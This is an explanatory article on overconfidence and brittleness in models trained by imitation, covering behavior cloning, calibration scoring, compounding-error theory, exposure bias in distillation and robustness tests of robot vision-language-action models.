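# Overconfidence and brittleness in models trained by imitation on fixed datasets

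## What is imitation training on a fixed dataset?

Imitation learning trains a machine-learning model to reproduce recorded behavior, from experts or anyone else, without scoring the results. The recordings might be hours of human driving, the movements of a robot arm guided by hand, or much of the text on the internet. If developers collect all the data beforehand, the dataset is fixed, and the model's outputs during training don't affect what data it sees next. Models trained this way steer cars, control robots and write text. They can be brittle, meaning they fail on inputs unlike their training data, and overconfident, meaning they show more certainty than their accuracy justifies.

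Imitation training is useful partly because it doesn't require a reward function. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that in many domains it is easy to demonstrate a task, such as grasping an object, but hard to write a reward function that would produce the same behavior. Imitation also removes the need for trial and error, which matters when an error could crash a car.

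### Behavior cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavior cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the recorded situation. An early example is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, by ALVINN's designer, Dean Pomerleau, describes the training. The network took a camera image shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels and had thirty output units, each standing for a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. While a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, the computer paired each image with the person's steering direction at that moment and adjusted the network to bring its output closer to that direction. The training included no signal for whether the van was on the road. After about five minutes,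 the network could drive the road alone at up to 20 miles per hour, including stretches it had not seen before.

Pomerleau noticed that a competent driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings never show the van heading off the road or the driver steering it back. He used software to shift and rotate each image into 14 extra ones, in which the van appeared out of position, and to compute the steering that would correct it. A long straight stretch late in the drive caused a different problem, because the network would "forget" curves and learn to always go straight. To prevent this, he kept a varied set of 200 examples in memory.

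### The next word as an action

Language models learn from text in the same way. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-word prediction as a special case of behavior cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the expert is whoever wrote the text. Each action adds a token to the text, and the longer text is the next situation.

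Where ALVINN produced a steering direction, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the single token that the author actually wrote, and the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability on that token:

loss = −log p(recorded token)

Suppose the recorded sentence is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 at that position (using natural logarithms). At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The training program adds up these losses over the whole corpus and adjusts the model to reduce the total. Foster and his co-authors write the objective for behavior cloning in the same form, with the recorded action in place of the recorded token. The most basic version of the objective counts how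 often the model's action differs from the expert's, while the logarithmic version depends on how much probability the model gave the expert's action.

That formula has no term for truth. If the page has "Sydney" where it should have "Canberra", the loss falls as the probability of "Sydney" rises. In training, the model also predicts each word from the author's preceding words, whereas in use it has to continue from words it produced itself. Theorists and experimenters have argued for years over whether small mistakes then grow, as they might for a car that drifts a little further from the lane with each error.

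### Which stages of a language model are imitation

Next-word training on a large corpus, or pre-training, produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually follow it with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prompts paired with written example answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out the two objectives, which are nearly identical. Both sum the log probabilities of recorded tokens, but fine-tuning counts only the tokens of the answer and takes the prompt as given. Fine-tuning is behavior cloning in which the prompt is the situation and the example answer is the demonstrated action. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison and adds that fine-tuning inherits the weaknesses of cloning, especially its dependence on good demonstrations.

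In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer to the prompt instead of imitating a recorded one. A reward function scores that answer, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. Jiang and colleagues show algebraically that supervised fine-tuning can be rewritten as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. An answer earns a reward only if it matches the recorded one word for word, and the reward is larger the less likely the model was to produce that answer. A correct paraphrase therefore earns zero, the same as nonsense, so pure imitation gives the model no signal that the paraphrase is better.

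| Stage | Who wrote the text | Training signal | Imitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Authors of web pages, books and code; increasingly other models | Probability of the recorded next token | Yes |
| Midtraining | The same, with more careful selection | Probability of the recorded next token | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or models writing example answers | Probability of the recorded answer | Yes |
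| Preference tuning | People or models, in pairs of better and worse answers | Probability of the better answer relative to the worse | Not strictly: it compares, though often on a fixed dataset |
| Reinforcement learning | The model itself | A reward for each attempt | No |

Few developers now run each of these stages just once, in order. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, includes all five stages and a separate one that lengthens the text the model can handle. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, report that frontier models now generally include midtraining, and that the data for supervised fine-tuning is mostly synthetic, so the "expert" is often another model. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning, reinforcement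 learning, fine-tuning on the best outputs of the previous stage, and reinforcement learning again. In the third step the model was imitating its own outputs, so the distinction between imitation and reinforcement learning is not entirely sharp.

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of the training process, covering six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest was trained to predict the next word on about 17 trillion tokens before any reinforcement learning. The team then ran reinforcement learning separately in five domains, merged the results into one model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning. The companies behind the strongest closed models give much less detail. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI names pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment as the work behind the model. Anthropic's system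 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining followed by "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning".

No leading chatbot is trained only by imitation, so overconfidence or brittleness in the finished product could come from any stage of training. To attribute either one to imitation, a researcher has to compare the model before and after the imitation stage.

The K2 Team measured how often an agent got stuck while working in a live computer terminal, sending interrupt or exit commands for five or more turns in a row. This happened in 12.9% of trials at the end of midtraining, 11.6% after reinforcement learning, and below 1% after supervised fine-tuning. The terminal data from the last midtraining stage included 446 turns in which the screen had not changed, and the recorded agent did not simply wait in any of them. In the fine-tuning demonstrations, it waited in 70.1% of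 such turns. The model had lacked examples of waiting, and imitating demonstrations that included them fixed the problem. The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is generally ineffective, since that training had not included this kind of terminal and still raised the share of tasks solved from 37.8% to 46.1%.

### Calibration and how to score it

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right, and it is distinct from accuracy. Confidence can be a number the model writes out, the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, or the fact that it answers instead of writing "I don't know" (abstaining).

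Suppose a model answers 100 questions, attaches 90% confidence to each answer, and gets 60 right. It is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A second model that gets the same 60 right but attaches 60% confidence to each answer is perfectly calibrated, although it is no more accurate. Neither model's confidence helps identify which answers are right, because that requires higher confidence on the right answers than on the wrong ones.

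A good way of scoring confidence should therefore reward both knowledge and candor. The usual choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Take the reported probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. Lower is better. If an answer really has a 0.7 chance of being right, then reporting 0.7 costs 0.09 when it is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, for an average of

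0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Reporting 0.95 costs almost nothing when the answer is right and 0.90 when it is wrong, and the average rises to about 0.27. The general formula makes the reason plain. With a true chance q and a reported probability p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term depends only on how uncertain the outcome is. The first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so an accurate report always does best. Statisticians call a scoring rule with that property proper. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty is the distance between the report and the outcome, rather than its square, then in the same example an honest report of 0.7 gets an average penalty of 0.42, while a false claim of certainty gets 0.30. Training on that score would teach a model to claim certainty about anything more likely than not.

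The logarithmic loss used in next-word training is also proper. With a true chance of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.61, and reporting 0.95 gives 0.93. Language models can still be overconfident because the loss applies to the probability of the next word in recorded text. If 70 pages in 100 continue a sentence with "Canberra" and 30 with "Sydney", the best possible imitator gives "Canberra" 0.7, which is accurate about the pages but gives little information about Australia. The loss also rewards accurate probabilities only in situations that occur in the data.

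### Distribution shift and hallucination

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Researchers call inputs far from the training data out-of-distribution. ALVINN encountered distribution shift on a dirt road with a ditch along the right side. The network learned to drive the road well in that direction, but on the way back it swerved from side to side. Pomerleau examined the network and found that it had developed only weak detectors for the road, whose edges were hard to make out, and relied heavily on the ditch, which was now on the left. While the ditch was on the right, steering by the ditch and steering by the road gave the same results, so the data did not distinguish between the two.

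Shift can also come from the model's own actions, since each turn of the wheel affects the next image. This does not always cause failure. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small behavior-cloning model on about 3.3 hours of demonstrations in a driving simulator, and it drove for hours without intervention, including on routes held out from training. However, the simulation had no traffic, which removes much of what makes driving hard.

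For a language model, an out-of-distribution input might be a question about an obscure statute, and the typical failure is a hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge without web access and grades each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Its hallucination rate is, roughly, the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. At launch, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. The gap between newer models is wider. In the K2 Team's comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 42.7% correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 40.1%, but their hallucination rates were 92.6% and 39.4%. The test measures confidence only coarsely because it does not ask for probabilities, but it can still show differences in overconfidence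 between models that know about the same amount.

Being wrong on an unfamiliar input and being confident while wrong are different failures with different fixes. Recording drives in both directions on the dirt road would probably have stopped ALVINN from swerving there. It would not have helped on the next unfamiliar road, where a warning for a person to take the wheel would have been useful. All thirty of the network's outputs stood for steering directions, so it could not give that warning. In a language model, more knowledge turns wrong answers into right ones, while better recognition of its limits turns them into abstentions. Abstention can also decrease from one model to the next. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, correct minus incorrect, was slightly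 lower, within the margin of error.

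## Do small errors grow when an imitator acts on its own output?

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a model's inputs in use come from the same source as its training inputs. An image classifier can meet this condition because labeling one photograph has no effect on the next, but a driving model trained by imitation can't, because its steering affects the next image it receives. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can therefore compound, and that the guarantee on an imitator's performance worsens with the square of the number of steps.

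### The quadratic bound

Let H be the number of steps in a task, and let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the imitator chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert reaches. Supervised learning can make ε small, but in use the imitator's own actions determine which situations it reaches. The bound limits how much the imitator's total penalty over a run can exceed the expert's.

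Imagine that both start from the same place. Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's situations and its error rate there still applies. Write ε₁, ε₂ and so on for the error rates at each step. The chance that the first mistake comes at step i is at most εᵢ. After that mistake the training data guarantees nothing, and in the worst case every step from i to the end costs the full 1, which makes H − i + 1 steps. Therefore

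extra cost ≤ Σ εᵢ (H − i + 1) ≤ H × Σ εᵢ = H²ε

The last equality holds because the H error rates average ε and so add up to Hε. One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can spoil.

Suppose a learner has a 0.001 chance of making an error at each step. If it recovers immediately, each error affects only one step. If it never recovers, the chance that it is off course at step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, and summing this over all steps gives the expected number of bad steps.

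| Steps in the run | Bad steps if it recovers at once | Bad steps if it never recovers | Bound, H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

For a learner that never recovers from an error, doubling the run from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the expected number of bad steps. The growth slows in longer runs because that number cannot exceed the length of the run.

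The bound is about twice the simulated damage at 100 steps because it also covers learners whose mistakes come early. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example in which the imitator's loss is (1 − εH) × J + H²ε, where J is the expert's loss. An imitator that errs only at the first step, with probability εH, and then incurs the full loss at every step would fit this formula. With ε at 0.001 and 100 steps, a tenth of its runs go wrong at the start and lose all 100 steps, so the average loss is 10. Without further assumptions, then, no general bound can be lower than H²ε.

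The most useful extra assumption is that the expert can repair mistakes. Suppose the imitator takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over for the rest of the run. Let u be the most that this action can add to the total cost. Ross and colleagues prove that the imitator's extra cost is at most uHε. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to H.

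However, ε in this second bound is the error rate in situations the imitator reaches, while behavior cloning controls only the error rate in situations the expert reaches. A skilled driver can bring a car back from the edge of the lane, but a clone may not be able to if its training data never included the edge of the lane. Pomerleau addressed this problem in ALVINN by training on shifted and rotated camera images, and Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, addresses it by having the expert label situations the imitator has reached.

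### Why longer runs need not cost more

The quadratic bound treats the error rate ε as independent of the length of the demonstrations, which Foster and colleagues questioned. A demonstration of 200 steps contains twice as many examples of the expert's behavior as one of 100 steps. If the model uses the same parameters at every step, it can learn from all of them, so its error rate per step should fall as demonstrations get longer.

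In the worked example, an error rate of 0.001 per step means that about 10% of 100-step runs contain a mistake. If training on 200-step demonstrations keeps that share at about 10%, the error rate per step has halved to 0.0005. A learner that never recovers then averages 9.7 bad steps in 200, which is 4.9% of the run, the same percentage as in the 100-step task. At the old error rate, it would average 18.8.

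To turn this into a theorem, Foster and colleagues used the logarithmic loss, the same loss that developers use in next-word training. The probability that a model gives to a whole sequence is the product of its probabilities at each step, so the sum of the logarithms over the steps is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. Minimizing the loss step by step therefore fits the distribution of entire runs, and standard results on fitting distributions apply. Rohatgi and colleagues restate the result in terms of the Hellinger distance D, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

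D² = Σ (√P(run) − √Q(run))²

Here P is the expert's distribution, Q is the imitator's, and the sum covers all possible runs. With n demonstrations and a class of N candidate models that includes the expert, the trained model satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n

If the quality of a whole run is scored between 0 and 1, the imitator's average score is at most D below the expert's. With a million candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations and δ set at 0.01, D² is at most 0.0037, so D is at most 0.061. This bound is the same for runs of 100 steps and runs of 10,000.

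This result requires the total reward for a run to stay within a fixed range. If every step can earn a point, the total reward the imitator loses can still grow with H, although the share of the possible reward it loses does not. The model also has to share parameters across steps, because with a separate model for each step, the class of candidates would grow with the length of the task. That class must contain the expert. The training loss matters too, since squared error and the simple count of wrong actions depend more heavily on H even when the class contains the expert.

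Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training imitators with the logarithmic loss and measuring regret, the gap between the expert's reward and the imitator's, after normalizing rewards so that short and long tasks were comparable. Regret did not depend on the length of the task in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and it fell slightly as the task got longer in the Atari game Beam Rider. These results fit the explanation that longer demonstrations supply enough extra data to make up for the extra chances to go wrong, though they don't show that errors never compound.

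### When the model cannot represent the expert

In practice, the class of models often contains no model that exactly matches the expert. A robot may see less of the scene than the person who demonstrated the task, a small model may have to imitate a much larger one, and no language model is likely to represent exactly the process that produced all the text on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues studied such cases, which statisticians call misspecification, and found that the dependence on H returns.

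The logarithmic loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a word that appears in the data. Suppose one candidate model matches the expert almost perfectly but gives a rare word zero probability, while a second is mediocre at everything but never gives any word zero. Once the rare word appears in the data, training chooses the second model. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that training can also choose a much worse model when no candidate gives probabilities near zero. They constructed cases in which the best model in the class has a squared distance of at most ε² from the expert, but the model that training selects has a squared distance of about ε²H, up to a constant factor, where H is the sequence length. If the best model's squared distance were 0.0001, the selected model's could be on the order of 0.1 for sequences of 1,000 tokens.

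Rohatgi and colleagues find that whether a better training method can avoid this depends on what the method is allowed to do. With unlimited computation, a known statistical estimator can use the data to select a model within a constant factor of the best one, whatever the length. That estimator requires an optimization that takes too much computation to be practical. A modified version of the logarithmic loss keeps the factor roughly proportional to H, and no objective that adds up a separate loss for each step can do better in general. This limit also applies to the step-by-step objectives used by algorithms that consult the expert during training.

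Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than every power of H, even for a simplified language model that computes each next-token probability from fixed features. For a vocabulary of two tokens, an algorithm can divide the factor by any chosen constant K, but a larger K requires more computation.

These worst-case theorems show that errors grow this way for some expert and some class of models, but not that GPT-style models trained on web text behave this way. They do remove the guarantee that Foster and colleagues provided, so whether errors grow in a real language model is an empirical question.

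### Continuous actions

Counting mistakes doesn't work when an action can take any value in a range, like a steering angle or the force on a robot joint. A clone that steers 2.01 degrees where the expert steered 2.00 has made a mistake by this measure, so even a close imitator errs at almost every step. The distance between distributions has the same problem, because it treats two deterministic drivers as completely different even when their angles differ only slightly. Theorists therefore measure how far the imitator's actions and positions are from the expert's, and ask whether small distances stay small.

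In a stable system, small errors should shrink. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of stability under which the effect of any disturbance is multiplied by at most a fixed factor ρ < 1 at each step, apart from a constant multiplier. If ρ is 0.9 and the multiplier is 1, a single error of 0.01 in an action leaves a deviation of at most about 0.001 twenty steps later. An error of 0.01 at every step adds up to a deviation of at most 0.1.

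Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that cloning an expert in such a system may not be safe. They constructed a family of tasks in which the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. If an imitator's action is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with random noise that doesn't depend on the state, its execution error is exponentially larger, in H, than the error achievable on the expert's data. Because the proof concerns the form of the policy, it applies to both behavior cloning and reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset.

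Exponential growth is far worse than quadratic growth. If a deviation of 0.001 grows by 5% at each step, it reaches 0.13 after 100 steps and about 17 after 200.

The argument uses two possible systems, each with its own dynamics and its own expert, and each expert would destabilize the other's system. The demonstrations don't show which system is the real one. Both systems are stable by themselves, so a learner that only had to keep the system steady could do nothing. But doing nothing imitates the expert poorly, and any policy that imitates well enough on the data destabilizes at least one of the two systems, because its own reactions to small deviations make them larger.

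Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of these hard systems. A standard clone, trained on squared error, drifted badly. Taking random actions or no action at all produced larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and over time both did better than every trained policy. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than the standard clone, and improved further when it committed to chunks of four or eight actions at a time.

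Chunking can limit error growth even though it makes the robot ignore its camera for several steps. Zhang and colleagues explain that the robot does not react to its own deviations while it carries out a chunk, so a stable system has time to shrink them. The system must be stable without feedback from the policy. Many robot arms are, because a fast low-level controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy requests.

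Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when a system is unstable by itself, no method that learns only from ordinary expert recordings can always avoid exponential growth in errors. Zhang and colleagues change the recordings by adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so the data also includes the expert's responses to being slightly off course. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, enough noise made cloning perform as well as more elaborate methods that go back to the expert repeatedly.

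This also helps reconcile the theory with the Walker2d result. The lower bounds show that cloning can perform very poorly in some continuous systems, even when the system is stable and the expert is smooth. But Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning works when the expert's runs are sufficiently spread out.

### Does every long text go wrong?

Tokens are discrete, so the exponential result for continuous actions does not carry over to text. A different argument, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun put forward in 2023, reaches a similarly grim conclusion. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

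(1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of an error at each token, e, is 0.001, a 100-token answer is error-free 90% of the time, a 1,000-token answer 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. Rohatgi and colleagues cite LeCun among those who have suggested that this kind of error growth is a fundamental limitation. The argument is the same as the worked example from Ross and Bagnell's setting, in which the learner never recovers from an error.

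The multiplication is valid if e can vary from token to token, because the probability of getting through n tokens without an error always equals the product of the probabilities of getting through each one, given no earlier error. Replacing these probabilities with a single constant is doubtful, because it treats errors as independent and equally likely at every token.

Errors in text plausibly come in clusters, because one misreading of a question can produce a dozen wrong statements. At the same average error rate, clustering leaves more answers free of errors. Suppose that answers of 1,000 tokens contain one wrong token on average. If the errors are independent, 37% of answers contain none. If they arrive in groups of ten, there is on average one group for every ten answers, so about 90% of answers contain no error.

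Some tokens also matter more than others. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "bridges", where the next token has to be exact, from "gardens", where several would do. A wrong sign in a derivation can make everything after it wrong, while writing "great" for "excellent" usually changes nothing. If only one token in fifty were a bridge, with a 0.001 chance of error at each, an answer of 10,000 tokens would contain 200 bridges and have an 82% chance of getting them all right. The proportion is invented, but the example shows how much LeCun's conclusion depends on counting every token as a bridge.

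The assumption that errors are permanent is at least as important. A language model cannot erase a token it has written, but it can write a correction or stop relying on the mistaken statement. Let r be the chance per token that an answer which has gone off course returns to a correct one. The probability of being off course after many tokens then levels off at

e / (e + r)

If a model goes wrong with probability e at each step and, once wrong, recovers with probability r, the share of wrong tokens settles near e/(e + r). With e at 0.001 and r at 0.02, that share is 4.8%, whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or a million. With r at zero it is 100%, which is LeCun's case. Ross and colleagues cite an older example by Kääriäinen (2006), whose error count matches a process in which a second error cancels the first. In that process e and r are equal, so about half the steps in a long sequence are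 wrong.

The recovery rate r depends on training. The K2 Team's terminal agents rarely got stuck after they had imitated demonstrations that included waiting, so r had been low in that case because the earlier data had no examples of how to get unstuck. LeCun's argument therefore accurately describes a model that cannot recover from errors, but it does not prove that next-token models are inherently unable to recover.

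An answer can go wrong without looking uncertain. The model computes each token's probability given the text so far, including its own errors. After writing that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it may well assign high probability to "harbor" and "opera house". Averaging the token probabilities over the whole answer could then hide the one place where the model was uncertain.

### How researchers measure exposure bias

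During training, a language model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Researchers call this exposure bias and use it to explain why errors compound in generated text. They measure it by comparing how well a model predicts the next token after correct text and after its own text.

The comparison needs an expert that can say what should come next in any context. Human authors can't fill this role because nobody knows how likely the web's writers would have been to continue a model's garbled sentence in any particular way. Researchers therefore mostly measure exposure bias in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model, because the teacher can supply its exact probabilities after any text.

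*DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) describes excess accumulated error, a measure that Arora and colleagues introduced in 2022. It compares two totals over a text of l tokens.

- R(l) is the student's total error after its own text. The student writes the text, and at each position the researchers compare its next-token probabilities with the teacher's. The error is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, averaged over the tokens that the teacher would choose. If the teacher gives a token 0.8 and the student gives it 0.4, that token contributes ln 2, or 0.69.
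- lε(l) is the same total after the teacher's text, so the student always continues from a context that the teacher wrote.

The measure is the difference as a percentage of the second total:

excess accumulated error = (R(l) − lε(l)) / lε(l) × 100%

Suppose a student's error is 0.5 per token when it continues the teacher's text, or 50 over 100 tokens, and the total rises to 60 when it continues its own text. The excess is 20%. Measuring at 200 tokens as well shows how the extra error grows with length. If the error per token is a fifth higher on the student's own text, the totals are 100 and 120, and the excess is still 20%. If the extra error grows with the square of the length, it rises from 10 to 40, and the excess doubles to 40%. The percentage can also fall as the text gets longer, which would be a sign that the student recovers from its errors.

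Dhakal and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 120 million and 340 million parameters as students of one with 1.5 billion, and a 1.1-billion-parameter model as the student of a 7-billion-parameter Llama. They found less exposure bias when the student learned to match the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final output. For the smallest student, this also raised the average overlap with reference answers from 17.6 to 21.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The students learned only from a fixed dataset, so exposure bias can be reduced without training a model on its own output. These models are all small and old by current standards, and the size of their exposure bias is weak evidence about a frontier model's.

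Wang and colleagues measure exposure bias as the student's error after its own text minus its error after the teacher's text. In their main experiment, they trained one student only to match the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities. They trained another to also predict a single token sampled from the teacher, which carries less information. With the mixed target, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student made larger errors after the teacher's text, but its exposure bias fell by more than those errors rose, and it scored better on benchmarks. They found the same pattern across several model families.

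The experiment bears directly on Ross and Bagnell's argument because a lower error on the expert's text did not mean a lower error in use. Developers who chose between the training methods by training loss would have picked the wrong one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how a small student behaves at the bridges. When trained on full probabilities, it keeps some weight on dangerous alternatives, whereas training on sampled tokens concentrates its probability on the safe choice.

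To find the bridges, they imagine forcing the teacher to write a particular token at one point and then letting it continue. The sensitivity of that point is the increase in the student's imitation error on the resulting texts. This is close to u, the added loss from one mistake in Ross and colleagues' analysis, but not quite the same as the harm to the reader. If the teacher follows a wrong minus sign with a fluent, wrong derivation, and the student imitates that derivation well, the measured sensitivity is low even though the answer is wrong. Both measures of exposure bias have this limitation, because they measure how closely the student follows the teacher, not whether either is right.

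*Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli, 2025) reports severe exposure bias in models trained to turn noisy recordings into clean ones by predicting audio tokens one at a time. The study tested each model twice, first giving it the correct earlier tokens and then making it continue from its own. It also tested a version that had not received the correct earlier tokens during the last five rounds of training. The table gives the word error rate, which compares an automatic transcript of the cleaned recording with one of the original clean speech.

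| System that makes the tokens | Correct history | Own output | Own output, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3% | 37.5% | 24.0% |
| DAC | 27.3% | 56.0% | 31.7% |
| WavLM | 20.8% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

For EnCodec and DAC, errors roughly doubled when the model ran on its own output. Both systems use several tokens for each time step of audio, and the model predicts them in parallel. Della Libera and colleagues point out that this raises the chance that at least one is wrong. With four tokens per step and a 1% error rate per token, about 4% of steps would contain an error. They add that, according to earlier experiments, such errors may have little effect on models of text.

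However, the speech comparison probably overstates the compounding. A correct history also gives the model information about the clean recording, so part of the gap may come from losing that information rather than from compounding errors. Excess accumulated error avoids this problem because it compares the student with a teacher that sees the same text.

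## How badly do imitation-trained systems fail when conditions change?

When a driving model trained by imitation drifts out of its lane, it puts itself in an unfamiliar situation. Conditions can also change independently of the model, as when someone moves a camera, rewords an instruction, or a new leader is elected after the training data end. Robotics researchers have measured most thoroughly how much such changes hurt performance, because they can change one thing in a simulator and rerun the same task.

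### Robot arms in simulation

Many of these tests build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The tested systems are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot arm movements. Developers train them mostly to imitate recorded demonstrations.

The standard LIBERO test reuses the training tasks, with the objects shifted so slightly that a person can't see the difference (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *LIBERO-PRO*). Success rates above 90% are common on this test. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while changing seven features of the scene, one at a time. The table gives the success rates (%) of five of the models.

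| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Lighting | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 76.5 |

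Only some of the changes Fei and colleagues call modest are small. They turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, but they also moved it to as much as twice its normal distance, or around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees. Failure is less surprising with a 75-degree cone than with a 15-degree one.

Part of the difference between models comes from hardware. OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist that shows the gripper up close. When the main camera moved, the model succeeded 59.7% of the time with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it. The wrist camera also accounts for much of the resistance to lighting changes. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time.

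Zhou and colleagues found that robot models handled extra objects on the table fairly well but did much worse when the target object was somewhere new. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the target had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator. A stronger model, π0.5, still had some success up to about 0.4. The arm tended to reach for the place where the object had been in the demonstrations. When the researchers removed the salad dressing the robot was supposed to pick up, it went through the motion of grasping it anyway, and when they put a can of alphabet soup in its place, the robot picked up the soup.

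Neither study measured confidence, which can't be inferred from success rates. However, the robot closed its gripper on empty air, which shows that its behavior gave no warning.

The models seemed to tolerate reworded instructions mostly because they ignored the instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks barely changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the robot usually carried out the original task. Zhou and colleagues replaced the instructions with strings of random letters and got nearly the same movements. In the demonstrations, the scene alone often determined the task, so a model could predict the expert's movements without using the instruction.

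A model that ignores the meaning of an instruction can still fail because of its wording. When *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) added distracting content to the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT kept less than 1% of its normal success rate, though five of the seven models in that test kept 60% or more. The study ran each model 13,200 times under 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. The models succeeded 79% to 97% of the time in normal conditions and 40% to 63% on average under disturbance. π0.5 did best in both, at 97.0% and 62.7%.

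The averages also hide sudden failures. As motion blur increased from mild to strong, π0.5 fell from 67% of its normal success rate to 36% and then to 0.5%, while another model, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68%. Testing only with mild blur would not have revealed this difference.

Newer models do better on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a score of 87.8% across all the benchmark's changes, against 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT in the original study. The new model has the same weak points as older ones, scoring 60.9% when the camera moved and 58.4% when the layout changed. Robustness to one change is also a poor guide to robustness to another. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a model called w²VLA got the best score of any model on noisy images, 88.1%, but scored 9.8% when the camera moved.

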